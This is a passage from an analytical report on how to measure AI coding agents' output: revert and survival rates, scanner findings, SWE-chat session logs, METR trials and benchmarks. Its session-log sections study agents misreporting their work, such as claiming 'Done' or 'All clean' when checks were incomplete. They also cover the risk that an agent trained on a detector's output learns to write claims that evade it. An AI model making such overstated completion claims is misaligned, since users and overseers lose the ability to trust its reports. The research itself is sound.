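The human figure is surprisingly high compared with that for dotnet/runtime, where Microsoft found that 0.8% of the pull requests not written by Copilot were reverted. Kraishan's method may explain much of the gap. The study collected later commits to each pull request's most-changed file and flagged those whose messages looked like reverts. If it did not check what each commit undid, a pull request could count as reverted because someone undid an unrelated change to the same file. Frequently edited files would then have high revert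 rates whatever the quality of the code.

That would particularly affect the comparison with Codex. The human pull requests come from 810 projects, in which all five agents together had 9,750 pull requests. The revert analysis includes 17,756 from Codex alone, so at least 8,000 of those must come from other projects. If those projects are smaller or less active, that would lower Codex's revert rate. The figures are some evidence that maintainers don't regularly have to undo agents' work, but weak evidence that Codex's code is twice as reliable as people's.

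### How long known issues remain

Some issues that scanners can detect still get merged, and researchers can track them over time. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,579 commits by five AI coding tools in 6,299 repositories. The researchers ran static analysis before and after each commit, attributed any new issues to that commit, and checked whether each issue was still in the latest version of the project.

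About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, for a total of 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it fail. Another 6.0% were correctness issues and 4.7% security issues. The most common smell, with 41,374 cases, was code that catches every kind of error, which can produce the quiet failures described in *AIRA*.

Of the issues that the researchers could track, 22.7% were still there at the end of the study. The share did not fall steadily with age. It was 21.3% for issues less than three months old, 28.2% at three to six months, 19.4% at six to nine months and 22.8% beyond that. Nearly four fifths of the newest issues had already gone, so many seem to disappear early. But the age groups come from different commits and projects, so they can't show how the same issues fare over time.

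Issues seem to disappear much faster than ordinary code. In Xia and Miller's projects, about three quarters of agents' lines were still unmodified at the end, while less than a quarter of the issues in this study remained. If people had changed code without regard to its faults, far more of the issues should have survived, although the two studies cover different projects and a single commit can remove thousands of issues. Many projects run scanners themselves, so their developers would see the same issues that the researchers counted.

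Even obvious faults can take weeks to repair, however. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting data from websites, Devin added a function that used a variable named "cache" without defining it. The function failed on every call, but the maintainer didn't fix it for 42 days. In a Microsoft project, Copilot inserted a user-supplied name directly into a database query, which could have let an attacker run their own commands, and the code remained for several weeks. Neither fault would have shown up in a two-week churn figure.

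In Liu and colleagues' study, AI tools fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and found that some contained severe bugs. Some agents introduced many more issues than others, but most of the difference disappeared once the researchers took the size of each change into account. Differences in issue counts between agents may therefore be a poor measure of quality.

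### What changed when projects adopted Cursor

More code means more places for faults, even if each line is as good as before. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. It dated adoption from the first appearance of a Cursor settings file.

The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose scanner warnings rise from 1,000 to 1,500 in the adopting projects and from 1,000 to 1,150 in the others. The adopting projects' warnings would probably have grown by 15% anyway, to 1,150, so the estimated effect of adoption is 1,500 / 1,150, or about 30% more warnings. He et al. used a more elaborate version that predicts how each project would have changed without Cursor and also adjusts for characteristics such as its age and number of contributors.

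| Outcome | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +28.6% |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% |
| Duplicated code | +7.0% (not significant) |
| Code complexity | +41.6% |

In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have. The gain had disappeared after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

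Warnings increased mainly because there was more code. In a further model that accounted for the size of the codebase, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, so the increase does not show that Cursor made each line worse. Complexity, which measures how hard the code's branches and loops are to follow, was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. Complex code isn't necessarily faulty, but faults in it are harder for a reviewer to spot.

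He and colleagues estimate that rising complexity slows later development. By their figures, though, complexity would have to roughly triple or more to cancel out Cursor's initial boost. They suspect that many developers also became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. The settings file can't show how much anyone used Cursor, and some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools. The data end in August 2025, so the results may not apply to current agents.

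*GenAI's Hidden Cost* (Niemeyer and Wessel, 2026) found a more mixed pattern in 1,091 Python projects. After the change it studied, problems in the code itself accumulated faster in small and medium projects, but not in large ones. Large projects reduced problems in their overall architecture faster than before, while problems in their more detailed design increased. An average over all projects would hide these differences.

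### Faults that appear in neither count

The faulty condition in the invoice export would pass all of these checks. It is a valid comparison of two dates, so a scanner would not flag it. Scanners can catch an undefined variable because it is wrong in any program, but whether an invoice dated 31 May belongs in the May export depends on what the company asked for. There will also be no bug fix to count until somebody notices the missing invoices.

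Checking the scanner's findings by hand can reveal false alarms but not faults that the scanner missed. Liu and colleagues inspected 99 reported issues and judged about 86% of them to be real. They also give a recall of 100%, which would normally mean that the tools missed nothing. But their sample contained only issues that the tools had reported, so it couldn't include any missed faults.

Undiscovered faults could change the comparison between agents and humans in either direction, depending on whose code maintainers examine more closely. The Firecrawl bug lasted six weeks even though it produced an error every time the function ran, and the invoice export produces no error.

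## What session logs show about kept code and false completion claims

Session logs record what an agent told its user, what it had done by then, and how much of its work never reached a commit. Studies of merged code can't show any of this because they have only the code and its later history. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) published a large collection of session logs in *SWE-chat*, which two later studies of agents' misreporting also use.

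The developers in SWE-chat had installed Entire, a free tool that saves each session with a coding agent and links it to the resulting commits. The September 2026 version of SWE-chat contains almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user prompts from 707 public repositories. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

### How much of an agent's output users commit

Baumann and colleagues replayed every edit an agent had made, in order, and labelled each line as the agent's or as already there. They then checked which of the agent's lines were in the commit. From this they calculate two percentages:

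coding efficiency = agent's lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote

code survival rate = agent's lines in the commit / agent's lines in its final version

The denominator for coding efficiency includes lines that the agent later replaced, and the one for the code survival rate leaves them out. Suppose an agent writes 200 lines and then replaces 20 of them with 20 new ones, and the user commits 150 lines of the result. Coding efficiency is 150 / 220, or 68%, and the code survival rate is 150 / 200, or 75%.

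In SWE-chat, users committed 59.4% of everything the agents wrote and 65.4% of what was left after the agents' own rewrites. Agents overwrote about 8% of their output, and users deleted about 30% and edited roughly 3%. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand and found that 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form.

Both percentages only cover the period up to the commit. The code survival rate therefore differs from the measures in the survival studies, which track code from the merge onward. It is closer to Keep Rate, except that Keep Rate is measured after fixed intervals.

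### More code kept, more security findings

The share of the agent's code that users commit depends on how they work with the agent. Baumann and colleagues sort sessions by who wrote the committed code. They call a session "vibe coding" if the agent wrote at least 99% of that code, regardless of how closely anyone read it.

| | Human wrote everything | Both wrote code | Agent wrote nearly everything |
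|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 25.0% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Committed share of all agent output | – | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Committed share of net agent output | – | 62.6% | 69.9% |
| New security findings per 1,000 added lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Security findings fixed per 1,000 added lines | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Median cost per 100 committed lines | $1.33 | $0.92 | $2.71 |

When the agent wrote nearly all the code, users committed 65.0% of its output, compared with 55.9% when the user and agent both wrote code. But the commits written almost entirely by the agent introduced about 3.8 times as many security findings per line as purely human commits, and three times as many as commits with code from both. A company that compared the two ways of using an agent by retention would therefore prefer the one that introduced more security findings.

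Baumann and colleagues suggest that the share may be higher because the agent's output fitted the task better or because users examined it less closely. Less close examination would be a lower d in the retention model. They can't separate these explanations with their data.

In Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and the rate was similar in all three groups. People who leave the writing to an agent evidently still complain when they dislike the result, which counts against simple carelessness. But a user can object to the look of a page without having read any code, and the objections were labelled by a language model whose labels matched human judgments in only 79 of 100 test cases.

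The way sessions are sorted may also contribute to the 9-point gap between the groups. If an agent writes 100 lines and the user replaces 30 by hand, the session no longer counts as one in which the agent wrote nearly everything, so some heavily repaired sessions end up in the middle column. Direct edits account for only about 1 of the 9 points, so this effect is probably small, unless users often deleted the agent's code and wrote their own version elsewhere.

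The security figures come from Semgrep, one of the scanners that Xia and Miller used. Baumann and colleagues ran it on each repository before and after a commit and counted the new findings. Xia and Miller found a difference in the same direction, but their ratios were much smaller, even for severe findings.

The factor of 3.8 may partly reflect the kinds of files people commit. One rule produced 33% of the new findings. It flags automated workflows that refer to someone else's component by a version label, because the component's owner could later attach that label to different code. A project that sets up many workflows would get many findings from this rule, whoever wrote them.

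Commit size matters too. The rate across all commits is 0.13 findings per 1,000 lines, barely above the human rate of 0.12. If that figure pools the three groups, commits written almost wholly by agents contributed only about 3% of the added lines, or at most 6% allowing for rounding, although they come from 41% of the sessions. The other commits must then have been far larger. Some may have contained generated files or copied libraries, which Rahman and colleagues found to be much more common in human contributions. A large data file lowers the rate if it adds thousands of lines and perhaps no findings.

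Even so, these findings illustrate why a high committed share is weak evidence of sound code. A workflow with a movable version label and a web page that builds a file path from unchecked input both run normally until someone attacks them, so users have little reason to delete either.

### An opt-in sample without abandoned sessions

The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters who chose to install a new tool and publish their sessions. The sessions cover public code, and about 16% come from Entire's own repository. Agents may do better or worse in a company's private code.

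A more serious problem for any retention figure is that Entire publishes a log only with a commit. If a user throws away everything the agent wrote, there may be no record of the session. *AgentLogs* (2026), which presents a competing dataset, criticises SWE-chat as biased toward successful outcomes for this reason. If unrecorded abandoned sessions accounted for 20% of all agent-written lines, the committed share would fall from 59.4% to 47.5%. The percentages also exclude sessions in which humans wrote all the committed code, even if the user rejected code that an agent had written.

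In the first release of SWE-chat, in April 2026, the committed share was only 44.3%. If those older sessions make up a third of the current version and every session counts equally, the newer ones must average about 67%. Better agents could explain some of the rise, but the sample also changed. The number of repositories more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Sessions in which the agent writes nearly all the code also became more common, but even a complete switch from shared coding to such sessions would add only 9 points. Comparing the two releases is therefore of little use to a company that wants to know whether its own agents are improving.

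### What users object to

Complaints, like deleted code, are a sign that a user was unhappy. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for complaints in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from an early version of SWE-chat, and the rest came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories.

A language model read each session and listed the episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant and the developer objected. A second pass removed almost half of the candidates because the quoted messages did not support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two people checked a random 200 and judged 93% genuine.

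In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work. Only two problems were more common: breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misunderstanding the request (26.95%). One episode can involve several problems. In a typical case, a developer asked an agent to check again, item by item, that a task was complete and working. The agent reported that all ten parts were in place, but the developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error because the database lacked the column the new feature needed.

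Misreported work and faulty code also appeared in the same session 1.2 times as often as expected by chance. This is consistent with false completion claims and defects tending to occur together, at least among those that users noticed.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell while the share involving misreported work grew, so the growing share does not mean that misreporting became more frequent. Command-line agents had about 5 episodes per 100 user messages, and 26.7% of those involved misreported work. Agents inside a code editor had 13 episodes per 100 messages, and 20.4% involved misreported work. Command-line agents thus had a larger share of episodes involving misreported work, but only about half as many noticed misreports, roughly 1.4 per 100 messages against 2.7.

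Command-line sessions became more common over the period, which by itself would lower the overall rate and raise the share of misreports. When Tang and colleagues looked at each kind of session separately, the share still rose, but the increase was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that training may reward working code and confident completion more than honest reporting. Their data are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

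By design, the study excludes false claims that users did not notice and cases where they noticed but fixed the code without saying so. A falling rate of episodes could therefore mean that agents are making fewer mistakes or that users are catching fewer of them, for example because false claims have become harder to detect.

There is no direct estimate of how many cases the method misses, but *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) gives some idea from ordinary chat. Potts and Sudhof used a language model to look for failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations with a failure, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. The figure was 50% among those with more than one user message, which are more like coding sessions. People who use coding agents may notice more failures because they can run the program, but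 they also have far more to check than a single chat answer.

### Unsupported claims in 435 work reports

Yang and colleagues estimated, without relying on user complaints, how often agents misreport their work. They drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and looked for one complete work report in each. After they excluded sessions with no usable report, and reports that were about something other than the agent's work or too unclear to classify, 435 reports remained.

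One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and the tool records that preceded it, and another verified the labels. The rules were:

- A claim is faithful if the records support it for the scope, the conditions and the version of the code that it describes.
- A claim is unfaithful if the records contradict it, or if it clearly asserts more than they establish. The absence of a test isn't enough.
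- A claim stays unresolved if the necessary records are missing.

By these rules, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, with the usual margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. Reports with unresolved claims stayed in the denominator, so the true figure could be higher. Unfaithful claims also included those that went beyond the evidence but may have been true, and harmless mistakes such as a wrong count in an otherwise usable comparison.

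Unfaithful claims tended to cluster. Of the affected reports, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. Yang and colleagues later tested a detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports, and the percentages they published for it imply that 484 of those claims, about one in five, were unfaithful. If such claims were scattered at random, nearly three quarters of the reports would contain at least one. A reader who finds one false statement in a report therefore has good reason to check the rest.

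Another log-based study found that accuracy was higher when measured per claim than per response. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) examined the full history of a 21,000-line tool that Claude wrote without any human code. Claude was right 94.3% of the time when it reported or verified a fact, but about one in every four or five responses contained at least one error. If a response makes five independent statements that are each 94.3% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is 0.943⁵, or about 75%. The study covered one project with one user, so its rates may not be typical.

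Counting only severe cases gives a much lower figure. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Transluce, which studies AI systems, used automated judges to look for severe overselling of success. The judges found it in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions. This doesn't contradict the 37% figure, which counts any unsupported claim in a work report, and neither figure measures how often agents lie.

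### What agents get wrong about their own work

To classify the claims, Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 passages from SWE-chat that Tang and colleagues had labelled as misreported work, rather than with the 435 reports. They kept the passages in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the mistake. They also checked each claim against the records instead of relying on an admission alone. They classified 339 claims this way and left another 56 unresolved.

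| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | A plugin "should start normally", after a test that used a stand-in for the real program. It hung on the user's next attempt. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent counted 14 open tasks, but the folder held 10. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without ruling out the others. |
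| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check belonged to an older version. |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.)

Agents overstated success in three main ways. In 32.4% of all the claims, the agent said something was complete when a required part was missing. In 20.9%, the code failed under some conditions to do what the agent had promised. In 16.5%, the agent treated an intermediate step, such as a successful build, as proof that the whole feature worked.

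These shares describe mistakes that users challenged and agents conceded. Users can easily notice a missing button, but they may never discover that an agent explained a bug wrongly if the bug disappears. The proportions among unnoticed mistakes could be quite different.

The agents had usually made real edits and run real checks, but then claimed more than those checks could establish. Such claims are harder to catch than outright fabrications because a user who looks for evidence will find some.

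### Three claims and the metrics around them

In one session, an agent had to update an existing pull request. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, pushed the result and reported "Done." But the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request took its code from the contributor's fork (their own copy of the repository). When the user asked why the pull request still showed conflicts, the agent tried another branch name in the wrong repository before it found the mistake.

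Another agent had to replace the text boxes for choosing a domain with a drop-down menu. It changed one form and the code behind it, the build succeeded, and it reported that "All changes are in place". But the controls on the same page for adding and editing entries directly in the list still used text boxes.

The third case is the hardest to see from outside. A program offered users a list of earlier sessions to restore, and the agent had to exclude those that already belonged to the project's main branch. It wrote a function to look them up and a loop to filter them out, and the tests passed. It then reported that the program filtered them out before displaying the results. But under one condition, the lookup function returned before identifying the sessions on the main branch, so the filter had nothing to compare against and left every session in the list.

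Yang and colleagues did not calculate passive metrics for these sessions, but the definitions determine most of what they would have recorded.

| Case | Before the user checked | After a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong repository | All lines count as kept. The pull request is open, so it has no merge decision yet. | The agent pushes the same commit to the right place. No line changes. |
| Missed controls | All lines count as kept, and the build succeeds. | Somebody changes the older text boxes. The agent's first edits can all stay. |
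| Bypassed filter | All lines count as kept, and the tests pass. | A few lines change, so churn may rise slightly. |

None of the passive metrics would have fallen before the user checked. If a maintainer had merged the second or third change based on the report, the merge rate would have gone up. Cursor's other measure, the user's reply, would have turned negative only when the user complained, and might have counted as a success if the user had moved on.

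The first two cases also show a weakness in retention as a measure, which more careful users would not fix. In the retention model, a noticed defect always lowers retention, because somebody edits the faulty change. In these cases, the code the agent wrote was sound, but something was missing or in the wrong place. Retention is the number of kept lines divided by the number of lines the agent wrote, so work the agent left out is in neither number. An agent that correctly completes half of every task and reports the whole task as done could have a retention of 100%, even if its users notice every time.

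None of these studies examines whether users commit more of an agent's code after a false report than after an accurate one, although SWE-chat contains both the reports and the commits. The 65.0% and the 37.24% come from the same collection, but nobody has shown that sessions with more committed code have more false claims.

### Whether the agents meant to deceive

Calling a false completion claim deception requires evidence that the agent represented the truth in some form and misstated it to mislead the user. The logs rarely contain such evidence. Tang and colleagues tried to identify the cause of each episode from the conversation, but 48.17% of the cause labels for misreported work were "cannot determine".

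Ordinary error could account for many of the cases. One agent ran a code checker but kept only the output lines that contained the word "Checked", which removed any list of problems. The remaining line showed that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean." The agent may have been careless about what the line meant, and a wish to hide errors isn't needed to explain the report. In the case of the session-restoring program, the filter that the agent described did exist.

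The agent's later admission also doesn't establish that it knew its claim was false when it made it, only that it could recognise the mistake once the user had pointed it out. Some claims may still have been deliberate, but a training process that rewards confident reports could produce false ones whether or not the model intends them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents' reports in a laboratory, likewise leaves intent out of its definition of overclaiming.

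Whether a false completion claim is an honest mistake or an attempt to mislead makes little difference to the passive metrics, since users who believe the claim check less either way. It matters more for the remedy, because better records and clearer tool output could prevent honest mistakes but would do less against a model that had learned to mislead.

### What it costs when a user notices

Yang and colleagues followed 286 cases from the disputed report to the last step in dealing with it.

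| Follow-up per case | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 4.3 | 3 | 9 |
| Agent's tool calls | 35 | 19 | 86 |
| Recorded response and execution time | 12.7 min | 5.6 min | 32.3 min |

The measured time covers only the agent's responses and commands. It leaves out the minutes or hours the user spent reading the report, testing the program and writing a reply, so the user probably lost more time than was measured. Some of the follow-up would have been necessary even after an honest report, because the missing work still had to be done.

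Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9% of messages from other SWE-chat sessions. The share was still 30.7% after excluding the messages that first raised the problem. Broken software annoys people even when the agent describes it correctly, so the difference can't be attributed to the false claims alone.

### A detector that compares reports with logs

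Because the session log already exists, a company could check reports against it without waiting for complaints. Yang and colleagues built a detector, FaithDetector, that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to do this. It receives a work report and the preceding records, picks out the claims that can be checked, and looks for support for each. Its instructions draw on the categories from the admitted cases. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

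| | Precision | Recall | Unfaithful claims caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.9% | 87.0% | 421 of 484 | 42 |
| Plain question | 78.8% | 59.7% | 289 of 484 | 78 |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that were unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the detector flagged. The counts in the last two columns follow from the published percentages and the total of 2,356 claims.

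In one report, an agent described a list with "infinite scroll", but its code loaded the next page only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged this and the baseline did not. FaithDetector also raised some false alarms because it was too strict. In one case, an installation command had succeeded and would normally have created a file, but the detector raised an alarm because the agent had not checked that the file existed.

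FaithDetector's errors partly cancel when it is used to track the overall rate of unfaithful claims. It flagged 463 claims in a set with 484 unfaithful ones, so it would have estimated the rate at 19.7% instead of 20.5%. A company could calculate this rate for every version of its agent and compare it with the retention rate. If both rose, the company would have reason to suspect that users were checking less.

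The precision figure covers only alarms about claims that the researchers had already annotated, so it leaves out any false alarms about other statements. The annotations may also share some of the detector's mistakes, and the test was limited to reports from public SWE-chat sessions. Yang and colleagues recommend the detector as an aid to reviewers, not a replacement for them. They also warn against carelessly training an agent on the detector's output, because the agent might learn to write claims that the detector misses. The same problem arose when Cursor trained on its users' behaviour.

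A detector of this kind would catch the false claim about testing the invoice export, but probably not the faulty condition. If the agent had accurately reported adding the export and trying it on three invoices from the middle of the month, every statement in the report would be supported, but the export would still leave out the last day.

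## Controlled experiments on acceptance, speed and correctness

Experimenters can prepare tests in advance to check whether an agent's code is correct, which session logs can't show. Another problem with log studies is that people who accept a lot of code usually differ from others in experience and in the work they do. Experimenters can address this by assigning tools at random.

### Acceptance and task performance in RealHumanEval

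In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the models whose suggestions people accept most are also the ones that help them most. They gave 243 people, most of them students, 35 minutes to solve as many short programming tasks as they could in an online editor. Some had no AI, and the others had either code completion or a chat window. A task counted as complete only if the code passed tests the participants couldn't see. Those without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task.

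| Model | Completions accepted | Helpfulness rating (out of 10) | Time per task, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 4.2 | +10 seconds |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 3.3 | −64 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 5.1 | −78 seconds |

The acceptance rates put the three models in the same order as the helpfulness ratings, which fits GitHub's finding that acceptance correlates with perceived productivity. Task completion times put them in a different order. People accepted CodeLlama-34b's suggestions least often, but they finished tasks 74 seconds sooner with it than with the smaller CodeLlama-7b.

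The evidence for this reversal is weak, because the difference between 5% and 9% isn't statistically significant and the acceptance rates cover only code completion, whereas the times also include chat. GPT-3.5 came first on both measures, so acceptance was of some use. No model significantly changed the number of tasks people completed. The experiment shows that ranking models by acceptance can give the wrong order, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

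Participants often complained that CodeLlama-34b's completions were unrelated to the code before them or were in the wrong programming language. Such suggestions lower the acceptance rate as much as subtly wrong ones do, but they probably waste much less time because users can dismiss them at a glance.

Persistence matched the task times more closely. Accepted suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b were more often still intact after 15, 30 and 60 seconds than those from CodeLlama-7b. With only three models, though, the weakest would rank last by chance one time in three. GitHub's survey, which compared users of a single model, had found no relation between persistence and perceived productivity.

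Mozannar and colleagues also tested GPT-4o in the chat window. All of these models are now obsolete, and none worked as an agent that edited files by itself.

### METR's 2025 trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied people's real work instead of short exercises. The researchers, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

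Each developer listed tasks that needed doing, 246 in all, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, AI couldn't improve the result merely by splitting the work into more pull requests. The measure was

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

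In the raw data, tasks took 34% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers' forecasts suggest that those tasks happened to be slightly harder. Adjusting for this lowers the figure to 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

The developers had expected AI to make them faster. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, their average forecast corresponds to 76 minutes with it. Their estimate after the study corresponds to 80 minutes, but the measured effect corresponds to 119. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted about 61 or 62 minutes.

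The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's generations. Becker and colleagues cite this as one sign of the low reliability that probably contributed to the slowdown. Most developers reported making major changes to clean up AI code, and developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning AI output. An accepted generation could therefore take more time than it saved.

Counting lines of code would also have given the wrong impression. With AI allowed, developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work, but the work took 19% longer. A dashboard of lines per hour worked would therefore have shown a gain of about 24% (1.47 / 1.19 ≈ 1.24). Some of the extra lines may have been worthwhile, such as tests that a developer would otherwise have skipped.

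The AI-assisted pull requests were of similar quality to the others, although this was a qualitative judgement, not a count of defects. These projects review code strictly and the developers knew them well, so they probably noticed a large share of the defects (a high d in the retention model). Unreliable output therefore probably took up the developers' time instead of leaving faults in the project.

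The slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents. Developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old. Even with those models, Becker and colleagues expected that AI might speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code. The more durable result is that experienced developers misjudged whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, even after dozens of hours with the tools. Surveys that ask developers whether AI has made them faster or better are open to the same error.

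### METR's results with newer tools

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, when developers were moving to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
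| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates point to a speed-up but are compatible with no effect. METR considers them unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

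Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. If the developer submits only the six with the smaller saving, the trial measures a saving of 10%, although the average over all ten is 30%.

The first trial also had some of this problem. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* reports that its author held back tasks from the study that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The developer found it believable that the early models had slowed the work down, but much harder to believe of the models available a few months later.

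Agents also made tasks harder to time, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running and then couldn't say how long the first task had taken. Some developers reported that the finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation it included. Comparing only the times would miss these differences.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids task selection by giving every participant the same problem, speeding up a language model training script. Participants had eight hours of active working time and were randomly assigned to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

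Everyone in the pilot could use AI, so the result compares two models and doesn't show how much either saves over unaided work. It also comes from a single task. But METR could judge success by running the script, which is a better measure of progress than how much of the AI's code people accepted.

Fable 5 is recent but no longer the newest model. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. Those two lead Epoch's capabilities index, but none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A model that makes people much faster can still produce work that needs checking.

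### How agents' code changes as they extend it

Task time and the maintainer's decision to merge don't show how well the code will serve as a basis for later work. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 agents write programs and then repeatedly extend them. The 36 problems have 196 steps in total. At each step, the agent received new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

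One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files. Later the tool has to handle JavaScript and C++, then more complicated search patterns, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that ties the whole program to Python at the start has to rewrite much of it.

No agent got through all the steps of any problem without failing a test. GPT 5.5 had the best overall result:

| Tests that had to pass | Share of steps where GPT 5.5 passed |
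|---|---|
| Core tests, for behaviour that the requirements state or illustrate | 66.8% |
| All tests for the new step | 28.1% |
| All tests for the new step and the earlier ones | 14.8% |

At 58% of the steps where the core tests passed, at least one other test of the new behaviour failed. Someone who tried only the cases in the request would have been satisfied with those steps and probably kept the code. The last row is a strict standard because one early mistake that the agent never fixes counts against every later step.

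Orlanski and colleagues also measured "structural erosion", which is how far a program's complexity is concentrated in a few complicated functions. Each function has a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. A function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines has a mass of 200. Ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each also have a combined mass of 200, so a program of these eleven functions has an erosion of 50%.

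Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated code rose during 75.5%. The number of lines that agents changed at each step, relative to the size of the program, fell from 97.4% early on to 29.5% late, partly because the programs grew. Even so, a measure of how much code changes could improve while the program becomes harder to extend.

Telling the agents to write good code reduced both problems at the start but didn't slow their growth, and slightly fewer solutions were correct. The agents' code had twice the erosion of code in 473 human-written Python projects, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because the human projects had different purposes and histories. The experiment also had agents extend the code, and human developers might cope with it better or worse. The most recent models tested, such as GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7, now have successors.

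### Hidden tests after the agent's own tests pass

The *FEATUREARC* benchmark (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer agents on features from real projects. It has 73 tasks with two to ten stages each, reconstructed from the histories of 53 repositories. In one task, the agent first adds a command that starts a run, then one that also waits for the run to finish, and then support for files as input. Each stage comes with written requirements and the exact names and types that the new code must use.

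The agent kept the same session throughout, so it could consult its earlier work. It could write and run its own tests, but it never saw the results of the hidden tests. If a stage failed, the agent still received the next request and continued from the faulty code, as it would with a user who believed all of its reports.

Across ten agents, 62.7% of first stages passed, but the whole feature worked at the end in 28.5% of runs. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 5.5, fell from 83.6% to 49.3%. Of the 273 runs that passed the hidden tests for their last stage, 69 (about a quarter) failed the test of the whole feature, which a reviewer who checked only the latest change would have missed.

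The agents' own tests added little information. The last test the agent ran had passed in 73.8% of stages. The table shows the share of stages that passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour.

| | All stages | After a passed stage | After a failed stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regardless of the agent's own tests | 50.4% | 70.2% | 22.6% |
| When the agent's own tests passed | 52.7% | 71.3% | 24.5% |

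Knowing that the agent's tests had passed raises the expected success rate by only one or two percentage points. Knowing whether the previous stage worked matters far more, but the agent didn't have that information. Wang and colleagues found that earlier defects contributed to 72.9% of the failures in later stages.

In the stages that followed a failure, agents missed the earlier error 94.9% of the time, even though more than half of the files they changed in later stages were ones they had changed before. An agent leaving a line intact while editing the rest of the file is therefore weak evidence that the line is correct.

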